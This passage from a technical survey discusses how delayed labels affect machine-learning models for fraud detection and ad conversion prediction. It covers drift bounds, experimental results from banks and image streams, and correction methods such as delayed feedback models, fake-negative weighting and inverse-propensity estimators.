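The theory for immediate labels dates from the 1990s. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) credits Long (1998) with the (Va)^(1/3) bound and Barve and Long (1996) with showing that it is tight, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee an error of a smaller order. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012), by Mohri and Muñoz Medina, measures drift roughly as we do here, by how much it changes the errors of the rules in the class, so a change that affects no rule's error counts as zero drift, however large it is. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) obtains the same cube root for linear rules when some training labels are wrong, again with a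 window proportional to a^(−2/3).

No algorithm can avoid the delay term in the worst case either. While the bank waits for d labels, the true classes in a share ad of the payments could reverse or stay the same. The bank's records are identical in both cases, so any rule it picks is wrong on at least half of that share in one of them.

How much delay matters compared with other sources of error depends on noise. If some rule in the class gets every case right, sampling error falls as V/n instead of √(V/n), and the best window leaves an error of about 2√(Va). With the bank's numbers, that is 0.11 points, much less than the 0.6 points from delay. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gives a method that works without knowing the drift rate in advance, even if the rate varies arbitrarily. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) also doesn't need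 the drift rate, and its error is within a constant factor of the best window's. With late labels, though, any such method can detect drift only up to the last labelled payment. Unfinished labels also mislead it, as Yin and colleagues found with rules that choose their own window.

A bank's records show the trade-off between window length and age. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues trained models for *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* on about 1.1 million transactions that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, processed over 5.6 years. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one no better than chance. The table gives averages over several retraining schedules. The delay is 38 days, made up of 10 for the labels and 28 for releasing a new model.

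| Newest transactions used for training | MCC without delay | MCC with delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5737 | 0.5723 |
| 100,000 | 0.5819 | 0.5804 |
| 200,000 | 0.5867 | 0.5849 |
| 400,000 | 0.5875 | 0.5857 |
| All available | 0.5860 | 0.5841 |

More data helped up to 400,000 transactions, about two years' worth, and beyond that the older data slightly hurt performance. The best size was the same with and without delay, as the formula predicts, and delay reduced performance by a similar amount at every size. On LendingClub loans, the best size was 200,000, also with and without delay. The test was coarse, with only five sizes and small differences between their results.

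### The drift rate in practice

Counting in days is easier in practice. The drift rate v is how much a model's error grows for each day its training data age. In the example, the bound limits v to 0.02 points a day. A bank can also estimate v from its records by training one model on data that end a month before a test period and another on the same amount of data ending two months before, then dividing the difference in error by 30. The test period must be far enough in the past to have mature labels, so the estimate assumes that fraud still changes as fast as it did then.

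*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) includes a similar term in a rule for deciding which payments a bank may approve without human review. The bank audits a random sample of payments and computes an upper estimate of the fraud rate among those it would approve automatically. It then adds a drift allowance, equal to an assumed drift rate times the average age of the audits, and automates only if the total stays below a limit. With a limit of 0.5% and an assumed drift rate of 0.01 percentage points a day, the allowance alone equals the limit when the audits are 50 days old on average, so no number of audits would justify automation. If the true drift rate is 0.015 points a day, the guarantee at that age weakens by 0.25 points.

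The bank has to choose the assumed rate before it looks at the audit errors. Deng proves that no procedure can guarantee the current error rate without some restriction on how outcomes change, for the same reason that unlabelled data cannot reveal concept drift.

### Steady drift, sudden jumps and seasons

The bound is based on steady drift, but a leak of card numbers could start a new kind of fraud overnight after months without change. The bank would then have no labels from the new situation for d days, so the outdated model would stay in use for at least that long. A long training window delays recovery further, because old cases outnumber new ones for half the length of the window after the first new labels arrive. With a 30-day delay and a 60-day window, new cases become the majority only 60 days after the new fraud starts.

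Averaged over time, jumps add about as much error as steady drift of the same overall speed. If each jump adds J to the model's error and one occurs every T days, a label delay of d days alone adds J · d/T on average, which is the delay times the average speed J/T. If each jump raises missed fraud by 10 points, jumps occur every 100 days and the delay is 30 days, the average increase is 3 points. Customers, however, experience a 10-point increase for 30 days after each jump and none for the other 70. Once the delay exceeds T, the model is always at least one jump behind, and a longer delay adds little error if each new situation is unrelated to earlier ones.

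When change is seasonal, a longer delay can be less harmful than a shorter one. If the fraud risk of a type of payment follows a yearly sine wave of amplitude A, the gap between its value today and its value d days ago is at most 2A · |sin(πd/365)|. This maximum is 0.51A after 30 days, 1.41A after 91 and 2A after half a year, but zero after a full year. A bank preparing for Christmas may learn more from last December's payments, whose labels are complete, than from this October's.

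### Image streams: most of the loss comes early

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much label delay reduces accuracy on photographs in chronological order. At each step, a neural network classified a new batch of 64 or 128 images. It then received the labels for the batch from d steps earlier and trained on that batch together with older images from memory. Only the predictions made when a batch arrived counted towards accuracy. One dataset, CLOC, has 39 million photographs from 2007 to 2014, and the task is to identify which of 712 places each photograph was taken in. Another, CGLM, has 430,000 photographs of landmarks in 10,788 classes.

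| Delay in steps | CLOC, points lost | CLOC, loss per added step | CGLM, points lost | CGLM, loss per added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.44 | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 0.075 | 8.9 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 0.022 | 9.4 | 0.010 |

On CLOC, accuracy fell from 20.2% without delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps, and about half of the loss came in the first 10 steps. The loss per step was therefore larger at short delays. Extrapolating linearly from the first 10 steps would predict a loss of 44 points at 100 steps, more than twice the accuracy without delay.

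A hundred steps on CLOC are 12,800 photographs, or 0.03% of the stream. If the photographs arrived evenly over the years, 100 steps would span less than a day and 10 steps about two hours. The appearance of 712 places hardly changes in two hours. Botos and colleagues attribute the loss to a changing distribution, but they also cite Hammoud and colleagues' argument that images of the same class arrive in bursts, which fits these time scales better. When someone uploads fifty holiday pictures in a row, "the same place as the last one" is a good guess, and a network with immediate labels can learn to make it without using the image. A delay longer than the burst removes this advantage entirely, leaving only slower changes to cause further loss.

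Another of their experiments on CGLM supports this explanation. With delayed labels, accuracy improved when the network trained on random older images instead of the newest labelled batch, presumably because that batch came from a burst that had already ended. With a delay of 100 steps on CLOC, more training updates per step brought almost no gain. Given the same computing budget, none of the 12 existing methods they tried that also learn from the unlabelled images made up for the delay.

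Thieves also use a stolen card several times in quick succession, but complaints rarely arrive within the hour, so a bank rarely has the advantage that the network lost in the first 10 steps. The flat part of the curve is more relevant to systems whose labels always take weeks. These figures are therefore a poor guide to what a bank would gain by cutting its delay from 60 days to 30.

The Yearbook dataset has 33,431 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, and the task is to tell male from female students. The data contain a real jump around 1970, when long hair and afros became common among boys and every version of the classifier got worse. Without label delay, the drop in performance was small and short. With a delay of 10 steps (about three years), it was deeper but lasted about as long. With 50 steps (17 years), it was deeper still and lasted much longer.

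Over the whole stream, delays of 10, 50 and 100 steps lowered accuracy by 5, 20.5 and 34 points. These losses come from a slow start as well as the fashion change. With a delay of 100 steps, the classifier received its first label 34 years into the data, in 1972, and its predictions were guesses until then. A bank that deploys a trained model avoids the loss from the slow start.

### Delay relative to the speed of drift

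A one-month delay in labels matters more when fraud changes every week than when it changes over years. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) therefore sets the delay as a multiple of the drift's duration. It tests 15 learning methods, nine of which give extra weight to the rare class, on six synthetic and six real streams. Each synthetic stream has 100,000 cases and one concept drift in the middle, either abrupt or spread over 10,000 cases. For the gradual drift, delays of 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 cases correspond to ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2. The paper uses the same delays for the abrupt drift, where the ratio has little meaning.

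The score is the G-mean, the square root of the product of the classifier's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. A classifier that calls every payment genuine scores 0, however high its overall accuracy. On all six synthetic streams, the G-mean of the predictions made on arrival fell as the ratio rose, though one method gained slightly at the shortest delay. Whether the drift was abrupt or gradual made no clear difference.

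Awad and Sengar also tested continuous re-evaluation, which Grzenda and colleagues proposed in 2020. While a case waits for its label, the model keeps learning from the labels that arrive for earlier cases. After every 100 new labels, the model scores all waiting cases again, and the last score before a case's own label arrives replaces the original one. At a ratio of 2, re-evaluation raised the G-mean of the nine methods by 0.10 to 0.14. The final scores hardly depended on the delay, because by then the model had learned from almost every earlier case.

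Part of this gain may be unrelated to drift. Awad and Sengar describe no training before the stream starts, and at a delay of 20,000 the model has no labels for the first fifth of the stream. Re-evaluation also replaces the predictions made in that period.

The gain matters only where someone can still change the decision. A bank that approved a payment in March cannot use a better score in April to refuse it. Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, reject the method for fraud detection and online credit scoring because those systems cannot score the same case several times. This is true of the approval itself, but a bank could score last week's payments again and block a card before its next use, and a shop could stop an order it has not shipped. Even then, the gain would be smaller than the experiment suggests, because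 the experiment counts the score from just before the label arrives, when the complaint is about to reveal the fraud anyway.

Results on the six real streams were more mixed. Awad and Sengar did not know how fast these streams drift, so they set the delays at 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of each stream's length. They counted drifts with a standard detector that tracks a simple model's errors.

| Stream | Drifts detected | Effect of delay on arrival | G-mean gained by re-evaluation |
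|---|---|---|---|
| PAKDD (credit applications) | 0 | None | Within 0.01 of zero |
| Credit card fraud | 1 | None | Mostly near zero |
| Insects | 74 | Almost none | Within 0.015 of zero |
| KDD Cup (network traffic) | 64 | Small for most methods | Positive, larger at longer delays |
| Electricity (price movements) | 76 | Sharp loss at 0.1%, then flat | Mostly 0.005 to 0.025 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 45 | Several methods lost over half their G-mean | Over 0.15 for several, up to 0.247 |

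The number of drifts did not predict the loss. The Insects dataset had 74 drifts and almost no loss, while Covertype had 45 and the largest loss, presumably because its drifts moved the boundary between the classes further.

Electricity has one case per half hour, so the shortest delay, 45 cases, is almost a full day. Awad and Sengar attribute the early loss to the stream's daily cycle and the similarity of neighbouring cases. After almost a day the cycle is nearly back where it was, so the main cause is probably that the model lacks the labels of neighbouring cases. This would be the same effect as the bursts on CLOC.

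The flat result for card fraud is weak evidence that label delay does little harm in fraud detection. The dataset covers two days of transactions, so a delay of 1% is about half an hour. Real complaints take days to months to arrive, and the data may not drift in two days.

### Malware and the limit of the damage

In malware detection, labels are late because human analysts and sandboxes (isolated machines that run suspicious files to observe their behavior) can process only so many files a day. Botacin and Gomes (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, simulated this with DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, in 250 periods of 500 apps each. A random forest classified the apps, and a drift detector compared the forest's predictions with the true labels and triggered retraining when errors increased. Late labels delay both this trigger and the new training data.

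Their measure, exposure, counts a malicious app once for every period in which it goes undetected. With immediate labels, retraining roughly halved exposure compared with a model that never changed. Even a one-period delay had a visible effect. Every ten periods of delay added about 50,000 to exposure with one detector and about 60,000 with another that reacts earlier. Exposure would total about 750,000 if the system detected nothing.

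Botacin and Gomes report that exposure was 50% higher after 81 periods of delay with the first detector and after 61 with the second. Calculated from the figures per ten periods, the increases were about 400,000 for the first detector and 360,000 for the second, so the 50% appears to be a share of the maximum of 750,000, not of the exposure without delay.

Up to that point, exposure grew roughly in proportion to the delay, as in the bound. Beyond it, exposure was as high as with no retraining, because the model learned too late to help. Exposure counts a missed app again in every later period, so it penalises late detection more heavily than an ordinary error rate does.

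### Release lag

Labels are only one source of delay. At BGL BNP Paribas, a new model goes through four weeks of quality assurance and manual validation before it replaces the old one. When it goes live, its newest training transaction is already 38 days old, and that age keeps growing until the next release. With a new model every p days and a training window of m days, the average age of the training data in use is

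label wait + release lag + p/2 + m/2.

If the example bank waits 30 days for labels, takes 28 days to release a model, retrains monthly and uses the 67-day window from above, its staleness is 30 + 28 + 15 + 33.5, or about 106 days. The wait for labels accounts for less than a third of that. At a constant drift rate, halving the release lag would reduce staleness as much as cutting the wait for labels from 30 days to 16, without adding fake negatives.

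Simonetto and colleagues tested 15 drift detectors, along with retraining at fixed intervals. The best strategy had an MCC of 0.5909 without label delays and 0.5871 with them. By their calculation, ignoring the delays overstates the gain from retraining by up to 39.86%. Together with the two scores, that percentage implies an MCC of about 0.578 for a model that never changes, so retraining gained 0.013 without delays and 0.0095 with them. They estimate that an MCC difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the loss from delay would be about 1,100 transactions.

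Delay also changed the best strategy from a detector called Page-Hinkley to another, HDDM-W, which outperformed the best fixed schedule while retraining the model 32 times instead of 136. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the release lag after tuning the detectors, many of the settings they had chosen were no longer the best. A bank that chooses a detector from tests with immediate labels may therefore choose the wrong one.

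On electricity prices, where the data changes much faster, no retraining schedule with the 38-day delay beat the original model, which was trained on one year of data and never updated. When the total delay was 10 days, retraining helped if the model was retrained at least 12 times.

### Learning case by case or in batches

Some learning methods update the model after every labelled case, while others collect cases and retrain periodically. Updating after every case seems likely to reduce staleness, and two earlier comparisons favoured it. However, those comparisons used fixed settings and limited the periodic methods to windows of 500 or 1,000 cases.

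Amekoe and colleagues repeated the comparison with delayed labels on generated streams and on about 6.5 million bank transfers, of which fewer than 0.1% were fraudulent. They used data from before the stream began to tune the methods and train a first model, and they scored only the first prediction for each case. This time, periodically retrained models such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, predicted better than models updated case by case.

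Label delay removes much of the benefit of updating a model as soon as each label arrives. If labels take 30 days, a model that updates immediately learns from cases that are 30 days old, and one that retrains every night learns from cases that are 30.5 days old on average. The delay also removes the saving in storage, since both methods have to keep each case until its label arrives. Retraining on stored data also helps when fraud is rare, because the training data can include the few confirmed frauds from earlier months. It also gives staff a fixed model to inspect before release, although the inspection adds to the release lag.

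## Correcting for outcomes that have not arrived yet

If the bank knows how quickly complaints arrive, it can train on recent payments and correct for the complaints that are still missing. Most methods for doing this come from online advertising, where recent clicks without a conversion pose the same problem.

### The delayed feedback model

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed the delayed feedback model for conversions that can take up to a month. It trains two models together. One gives p(x), the probability that the event ever happens. The other gives r(x), the rate at which the event arrives if it is going to happen. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the recorded data under both models, has two kinds of factor:

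- A case whose event arrived after d days contributes p(x) · r(x)e^(−r(x)d). The event had to happen, and it had to take d days.
- A case still open at age e contributes 1 − p(x) + p(x)e^(−r(x)e). Either the event will never happen, or it will happen but takes longer than e days.

Training fits p and r by maximizing the product of all these factors. The system then scores new cases with p(x) alone. The second expression equals 1 − p(x)F(e | x), so the likelihood contains the same product that biased the uncorrected model. Training can estimate p and F separately here because it also uses the arrival times.

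Take a payment with p = 20% and the example bank's rate of 0.03 a day. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a fraud if nobody has complained by age e is

p e^(−re) ÷ (1 − p + p e^(−re)),

which is 20% on the day of the payment, 9.2% after 30 days and 1.7% after 90. The model treats an open payment as nearly certain to be genuine only once a complaint would probably have arrived.

For a rare event with a known delay curve, the estimate of p is close to the number of complaints divided by the sum of F over all payments. For the bank's three monthly batches, this is 23,609 divided by 2.36 million, or 1%, which matches the true rate. A 30-day-old payment adds 0.59 to the sum and a day-old payment adds 0.03, so recent payments add little information but don't pull the estimate down.

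### Learning the delay from the same data

The bank also has to estimate r, and for a new kind of fraud it may not have enough data. Suppose a gang made 1,000 payments ten days ago, half of them fraudulent. Victims reported about 70 in the first five days and 60 in the next five. If the reporting delay is exponential, the drop between the two periods determines the estimate of how many frauds are still unreported. The drop is 10, with a standard error of about 11. A drop of 21, one standard error larger, would imply about 270 frauds in total. With no drop, the complaints would put no upper limit on the number, and all 1,000 payments could be fraudulent. In practice, r(x) depends on features that the attack shares with older payments, so the model applies the delay it learned from those payments to the attack.

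The exponential shape can also be wrong. Suppose the bank fits a single delay rate to the alert and statement customers together, using payments that are 30 days old. About 33.4% of the frauds surface in the first 15 days and 18.5% in the next 15. An exponential curve through these two numbers levels off at 75%, so the bank estimates a fraud rate of 0.75%. The uncorrected estimate is 0.52% and the true rate is 1%, so the correction closes about half the gap. Letting r(x) differ between the two groups would solve the problem here, because the delay is exponential within each group.

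Real delays are often neither exponential nor smooth, and Chapelle's data contain periodic peaks. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) replaces e^(−re) with a general S(e | x), the probability that the delay of a positive case exceeds e. It builds S from bumps at evenly spaced points on the time axis, with heights that depend on the features. On a real dataset, this model predicted conversions better than the exponential one. However, a flexible curve provides no basis for extrapolating beyond the longest delays in the data.

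Yoshikawa and Imai trained the model with the EM algorithm, which repeats two steps until the estimates barely change. The first step computes the probability that each open case is positive, using the formula above. The second refits both models with these probabilities as weights, so the 30-day-old payment counts as 0.092 of a fraud and 0.908 of a genuine payment.

### Entering every case as a negative first

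The delayed feedback model needs the current age of each open case, so a system that trains continuously has to store its open cases and revisit them. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) wanted to avoid this when predicting clicks on video ads on Twitter. Their system published a new model every ten minutes, and in internal tests even a five-minute delay in updating was very damaging.

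Their solution enters every ad into the training data at once as a negative. If the user clicks later, the ad enters again as a positive, and the first copy stays. Suppose 100 cases have p = 0.2. The stream then contains 100 negatives and 20 positives, and the model learns

b = p ÷ (1 + p) = 20 ÷ 120 = 0.167.

Two methods recover the true probability p. Fake-negative calibration converts the model's output b after training, using p = b ÷ (1 − b), which here gives 0.167 ÷ 0.833 = 0.2. Fake-negative weighting changes the training through importance sampling, which weights each kind of case by its true frequency divided by its frequency in the data. Positives should make up 20% of cases but make up 16.7%, so their weight is 1 + p = 1.2. Negatives should make up 80% but make up 83.3%, so their weight is (1 + p)(1 − p) = 0.96. The weights turn 20 positives and 100 negatives into 24 and 96, and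 24 ÷ 120 = 0.2.

The weights contain p, which the system does not know, so it uses its current prediction instead. Ktena and colleagues prove that this still pushes the prediction towards p. If the model starts at 10% and recomputes the weights from each new prediction, its prediction moves to 18.2%, then 19.6%, then 19.9%.

For a bank, the distortion from b is small. A 1% risk becomes 0.99% and a 20% risk becomes 16.7%, so even without a correction, a 20% threshold would correspond to a true risk of 25%, compared with 34% for uncorrected labels at 30 days.

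These figures assume a steady flow, with complaints about last month's payments arriving at the same rate as frauds enter the stream today. A new attack breaks this assumption. After ten days at the earlier pace, 1,000 payments from the attack have entered as negatives and 68 have entered again as positives. The model learns 68 ÷ 1,068, or 6.4%, and calibration raises this to 6.8%, which is only the share of payments with a complaint so far. The true share of frauds is 50%. The delayed feedback model can do better because it takes the age of payments into account. If all 1,000 payments were fraudulent, 136 complaints would have arrived by now, so the estimated share of frauds is 68 ÷ 136, or 50%.

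In *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem in online shops. When a promotion starts, clicks surge but most purchases come later, which adds many fake negatives to the training data.

### A short wait, real negatives and estimated fakes

Yang and colleagues added a short wait before each case enters the stream. Cases whose event arrives during the wait enter as positives, and the rest enter as negatives. A case enters a second time, as a positive, only if its event arrives after the wait. The wait can depend on the features, since buyers take longer to decide on expensive products. The weights now depend on the probability that a case will turn positive after the wait and the probability that an observed negative is a real one. Two extra classifiers, trained on older data with final labels,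 estimate these probabilities.

Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) objected in *Real Negatives Matter* that repeating only positives changes the mix of features, because kinds of case with many positives appear more often in the training data than in reality. Their method, Defer, enters every case, positive or negative, a second time once its final label is known, so each case appears exactly twice. Defer also gives the model confirmed negatives, which are far more common than positives.

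The table applies each method to the 100 cases with p = 0.2, assuming that half of the 20 events arrive during the wait.

| Method | Positives in the stream | Negatives in the stream | Weight of a positive | Weight of a negative | Weighted totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-negative weighting, no wait | 20 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 24 and 96 |
| Elapsed-time sampling (Yang and colleagues) | 20 | 90 | 1.1 | 0.978 | 22 and 88 |
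| Defer (Gu and colleagues) | 30 | 170 | 1.333 | 0.941 | 40 and 160 |

All three methods recover 20% if the weights are exact. The first two would also get the mix of features right if they dropped the common factor, 1.2 or 1.1, from both weights. With no wait, the totals would then be 20 and 80, as in the true data. Defer would still have its other advantage, the confirmed negatives.

The weights are never exact, and Yang and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bias. If the classifier estimates that 100% of the 90 observed negatives are real, instead of the correct 89%, the model predicts a positive rate of 18.2%. If the estimate is 80%, the model predicts 21.7%. A longer wait reduces the possible error because it leaves fewer fake negatives.

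Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, argue that these methods remain biased because they still penalise the model for giving a fake negative a high score, though with a smaller weight. Their method, DEFUSE, estimates the probability that each observed negative is fake and counts that share of the case as positive and the rest as negative. In the example, 10 early positives get a weight of 1.1, 10 late positives a weight of 1, 10 estimated fakes a weight of 0.1 as positives, and 80 real negatives a weight of 1.1. The weights total 22 for positives and 88 for negatives, the same as in elapsed-time sampling, so with exact weights that method has no bias for DEFUSE to remove. Any gain must come from how the methods behave with estimated weights and limited data.

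### What the experiments found

Ktena and colleagues trained a neural network on 668 million video ads from four days and tested it on the following day. They scored each model by how much lower its average penalty was, in percent, than that of always predicting the average click rate. The uncorrected model scored 7.81, the delayed feedback model 12.11, weighting 13.54 and calibration 13.58. On a smaller public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, the corrections barely improved a simple linear model, which scored 17.26 without correction, 17.32 with the delayed feedback model and 17.29 with calibration.

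In a one-week live test, weighting raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55.10% and calibration by 54.37%, compared with the uncorrected model. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so part of the gain might disappear once budgets run out. Calibration adjusts the uncorrected model's probabilities without changing which of two ads has the higher one. In the offline tests by Gu and colleagues, it ranked cases exactly as well as the uncorrected model on both datasets. Since calibration raised revenue almost as much as weighting, the gain from both probably came from the level of the probabilities, which ad systems multiply by advertisers' bids. A bank that only reviews its riskiest 0.5% of payments would gain nothing from calibration, because it would still review the same payments.

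Gu et al. and Chen et al., all at Alibaba, each tested the later methods on 60 days of Criteo data. They trained an initial model on the earlier part, then updated it every hour and tested it on the next hour. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one.

| Method | Gu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First model, never updated | 0.8075 | 0.8307 |
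| Short wait, late positives repeated, no weights | 0.8348 | 0.8375 |
| Fake-negative weighting, no wait | 0.8348 | 0.8376 |
| Elapsed-time sampling | 0.8373 | 0.8396 |
| Defer | 0.8394 | 0.8382 |
| DEFUSE | not tested | 0.8408 |
| Updated with true labels at once | 0.8429 | 0.8500 |

Most of the improvement came from updating the model and repeating the late positives. In the test by Gu and colleagues, these two steps alone closed 77% of the gap between the frozen model and the one with true labels, and adding Defer's weights and confirmed negatives raised the share to 90%. In the test by Chen and colleagues, repeating positives closed 35% of the gap and DEFUSE closed 52%.

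Each paper found its own method best, and their results conflict on whether Defer beats elapsed-time sampling. Chen and colleagues attribute Defer's weaker result to its real negatives, which are 30 days old when they enter the stream. The results differ even more on the quality of Defer's probabilities. Gu and colleagues measured an average penalty of 0.3943, close to the 0.3891 with true labels, but Chen and colleagues measured 0.4800, worse than the frozen model's 0.4009. Implementation seems to affect the results more than the choice of method does.

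The live tests are also hard to compare because their baselines may differ. Defer raised the conversion rate by 8.5% over the pre-trained model in two parts of Alibaba's advertising system, so the figure includes the benefit of continuous updating. A variant of DEFUSE raised it by 2.28%, but Chen and colleagues don't describe the model it replaced. This variant predicts early and late conversions separately, because the early ones need no correction. Offline, it did better than DEFUSE when conversions counted for up to a week after the click and worse when they counted for a month. Chen and colleagues left the original delayed feedback model out of their comparison because it struggled to converge on their industrial data.

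### What carries over to a bank

Bank complaints arrive much more slowly than conversions. Within half an hour of a click, 42% of conversions in the Criteo data and 61% in Alibaba's data had arrived. On the example bank's curve, only 0.06% of complaints arrive in that time, so a short wait gains the bank almost nothing. Because disputes are open for 120 days, a confirmed negative is four months old before it enters the stream. Gu and colleagues found that Defer can confirm negatives earlier. It did best with a three-day limit, by which time 71% of Criteo's conversions had arrived, and longer limits changed little. The example bank receives 71% of its complaints after about 41 days.

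Gu and colleagues' method, designed for platforms that retrain in batches, fits a bank better. One network predicts whether the event will ever happen and whether it will happen within each of several fixed periods, such as 1, 3 and 5 days. Each case trains only the predictions whose periods have ended. A bank could use 7, 30 and 60 days, and a 40-day-old payment would train the first two. Each short-term prediction is the product of p(x) and the share of events that arrive in that period, so recent cases also help to estimate p(x). On an Alibaba scenario with a seven-day limit, the method raised the AUC from 0.8347 to 0.8385, and the conversion rate rose by 6% in a live test.

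Recent work changes what the model predicts. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, by Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), dealt with clicks that lead to several purchases at different times. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) deals with the amount spent, and *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) with purchases that the customer doesn't return. A return resembles a merchant's successful challenge to a fraud claim, since both reverse a label that has already arrived. *TWICE* (2026) addresses conversions over long horizons, which is closer to a bank's situation, and treats them as a learning problem with two clocks and two windows.

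### Inverse-propensity weighting

Another approach divides each recorded label by its propensity, the probability that the label would be on record. At 30 days, 59.3% of the example bank's frauds have a label, so each confirmed fraud counts as 1 ÷ 0.593, or 1.69 frauds, and every other payment counts as 0. The 5,934 confirmed frauds then add up to 10,000. A model trained to predict these values learns p(x), provided the propensity is right for each kind of payment.

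The method extends to the other steps between a fraud and its label. If e, r and m are the probabilities that the transaction is approved, that the fraud is reported and that the label arrives in time, the propensity is their product, e · r · m.

### The triply robust estimator

Dhama combines this weighting with a prediction for the cases without labels. In the simplest form, the estimated label for a case is

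f(x) + O · (Y − f(x)) ÷ (e r m),

where f(x) is a model's predicted fraud probability, Y is the label, and O is 1 if the label is on record and 0 if it isn't. A case without a label keeps its prediction. A case with a label also corrects the prediction on behalf of similar cases that have none.

Suppose 1,000 payments have the same features and 20% are fraudulent, but the model predicts 10%. Assume for now that genuine payments get labels as often as frauds do. With e = 0.8, r = 0.5 and m = 0.625, a quarter of the payments have a label, so each correction gets a weight of 4.

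| Payments | Number | Estimated label | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fraud | 50 | 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.7 | 185 |
| Labelled genuine | 200 | 0.1 − 4 × 0.1 = −0.3 | −60 |
| No label | 750 | 0.1 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 200 |

The average is 20%, although the model predicted only half that. Individual values above 1 or below 0 are normal, and a second model trained on them smooths them out. The estimate is also correct when the weights are wrong, provided the prediction is right. With f = 0.2 and a weight of 10 instead of 4, the corrections for frauds and genuine payments cancel, and the average is again 20%. With f = 0.1 and a weight of 10, the prediction and the weight are both wrong, and the average is 35%.

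This simple form is doubly robust, meaning that it needs either the prediction or the combined propensity to be right. The full triply robust version applies the same idea at each gate, using what the network learns along the way, such as the result of an extra identity check after approval or an investigator's findings after a report. At each gate, it needs either the propensity or the predictions on both sides of the gate to be right. A network that knows its approval rules and its delays but not its banks' reporting habits can then rely on propensities for approval and delay, and on predictions for reporting.

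Dhama also corrects for wrong labels. If 5% of frauds are labelled genuine and 10% of genuine payments are labelled fraud, the method replaces each label Y (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine) with (Y − 0.10) ÷ 0.85. A fraud label becomes 1.06 and a genuine label becomes −0.12, so the corrected labels equal the true labels on average. The bank needs to know both error rates, for example from a sample that investigators have checked.

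### Why the formula fails on ordinary card complaints

The estimator requires that every kind of payment has some chance of getting a label and that, among payments with the same known features, this chance does not depend on whether the payment is fraudulent. Card payments break the second condition, as they do for Dhama's bias formula, because customers rarely report genuine payments.

In the example, this leaves 50 labelled frauds and no labelled genuine payments. Even with a perfect prediction of f = 0.2, the 950 unlabelled payments contribute 950 × 0.2 = 190 and the 50 labelled ones contribute 50 × 3.4 = 170. The total is 360 out of 1,000, so the estimate is 36% instead of 20%, because there are no labelled genuine payments to lower it.

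Estimating the propensity as Dhama suggests makes this worse. The paper recommends training r on approved payments, with reported fraud as the outcome. If victims report half of the frauds and 20% of payments are frauds, this gives r = 0.1 instead of 0.5. The weight rises from 4 to 20, which brings the estimated fraud rate to 100%. The paper includes no tests on data, which would have made this error obvious.

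Plain inverse-propensity weighting still works if the propensity refers to frauds alone, since 50 labelled frauds with a weight of 4 give 200. The first step of the EM algorithm also gives 200, by counting each labelled fraud as 1 and each payment without a label as 0.2 × 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or 0.158. If the prediction starts at 10%, repeating the step raises it to 20%. Both methods need the share of frauds that victims report. The bank cannot learn that share from complaints alone, so it has to investigate some unreported payments itself.

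### Exploding weights, missing groups and changing delays

Small propensities make the estimates unstable. In the example bank, a fraudulent payment has a 3% chance of being labelled on its first day, so a fraud confirmed that day gets a weight of 34. Suppose a bank has 1,000 day-old payments of some kind, 10 of them fraudulent. There is a 74% chance that no label has arrived, in which case the estimated fraud rate is zero. If one has arrived, the estimate is 3.4%, more than three times the true rate. The delayed feedback model handles this better because it gives all 1,000 payments together about as much influence as 30 fully mature ones.

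Weights above 1 can also make training unstable. A confirmed fraud that counts as 1.69 frauds must also count as −0.69 genuine payments to keep the total at 1, and a flexible model can push its training loss below zero without limit by giving that case an extreme score. Ktena and colleagues tested a loss with the same weakness. It cancels the earlier negative copy of an example when the positive arrives. It raised revenue by 37% in the live test, but training diverged after two days.

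Dhama stabilises the weights with shrinkage, which pulls a small bank's estimated reporting rate towards the network average. In his example, a regional bank with 500 payments a month appears to report 15% of its frauds, against a network average of 60%. Shrinkage raises the estimate to 45%, which lowers the weight from 6.7 to 2.2. But if the bank really reports only 15%, the correction recovers a third of its frauds. Shrinkage makes estimates more reliable on average across many banks, but less accurate for unusual ones.

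Weighting cannot correct the estimate where the propensity is zero. If an issuer refuses every payment to a certain kind of shop, the estimate for those payments is f(x), a prediction based on other payments. The same applies to fraud with no victim to report it, such as purchases made to build up an invented customer's credit history.

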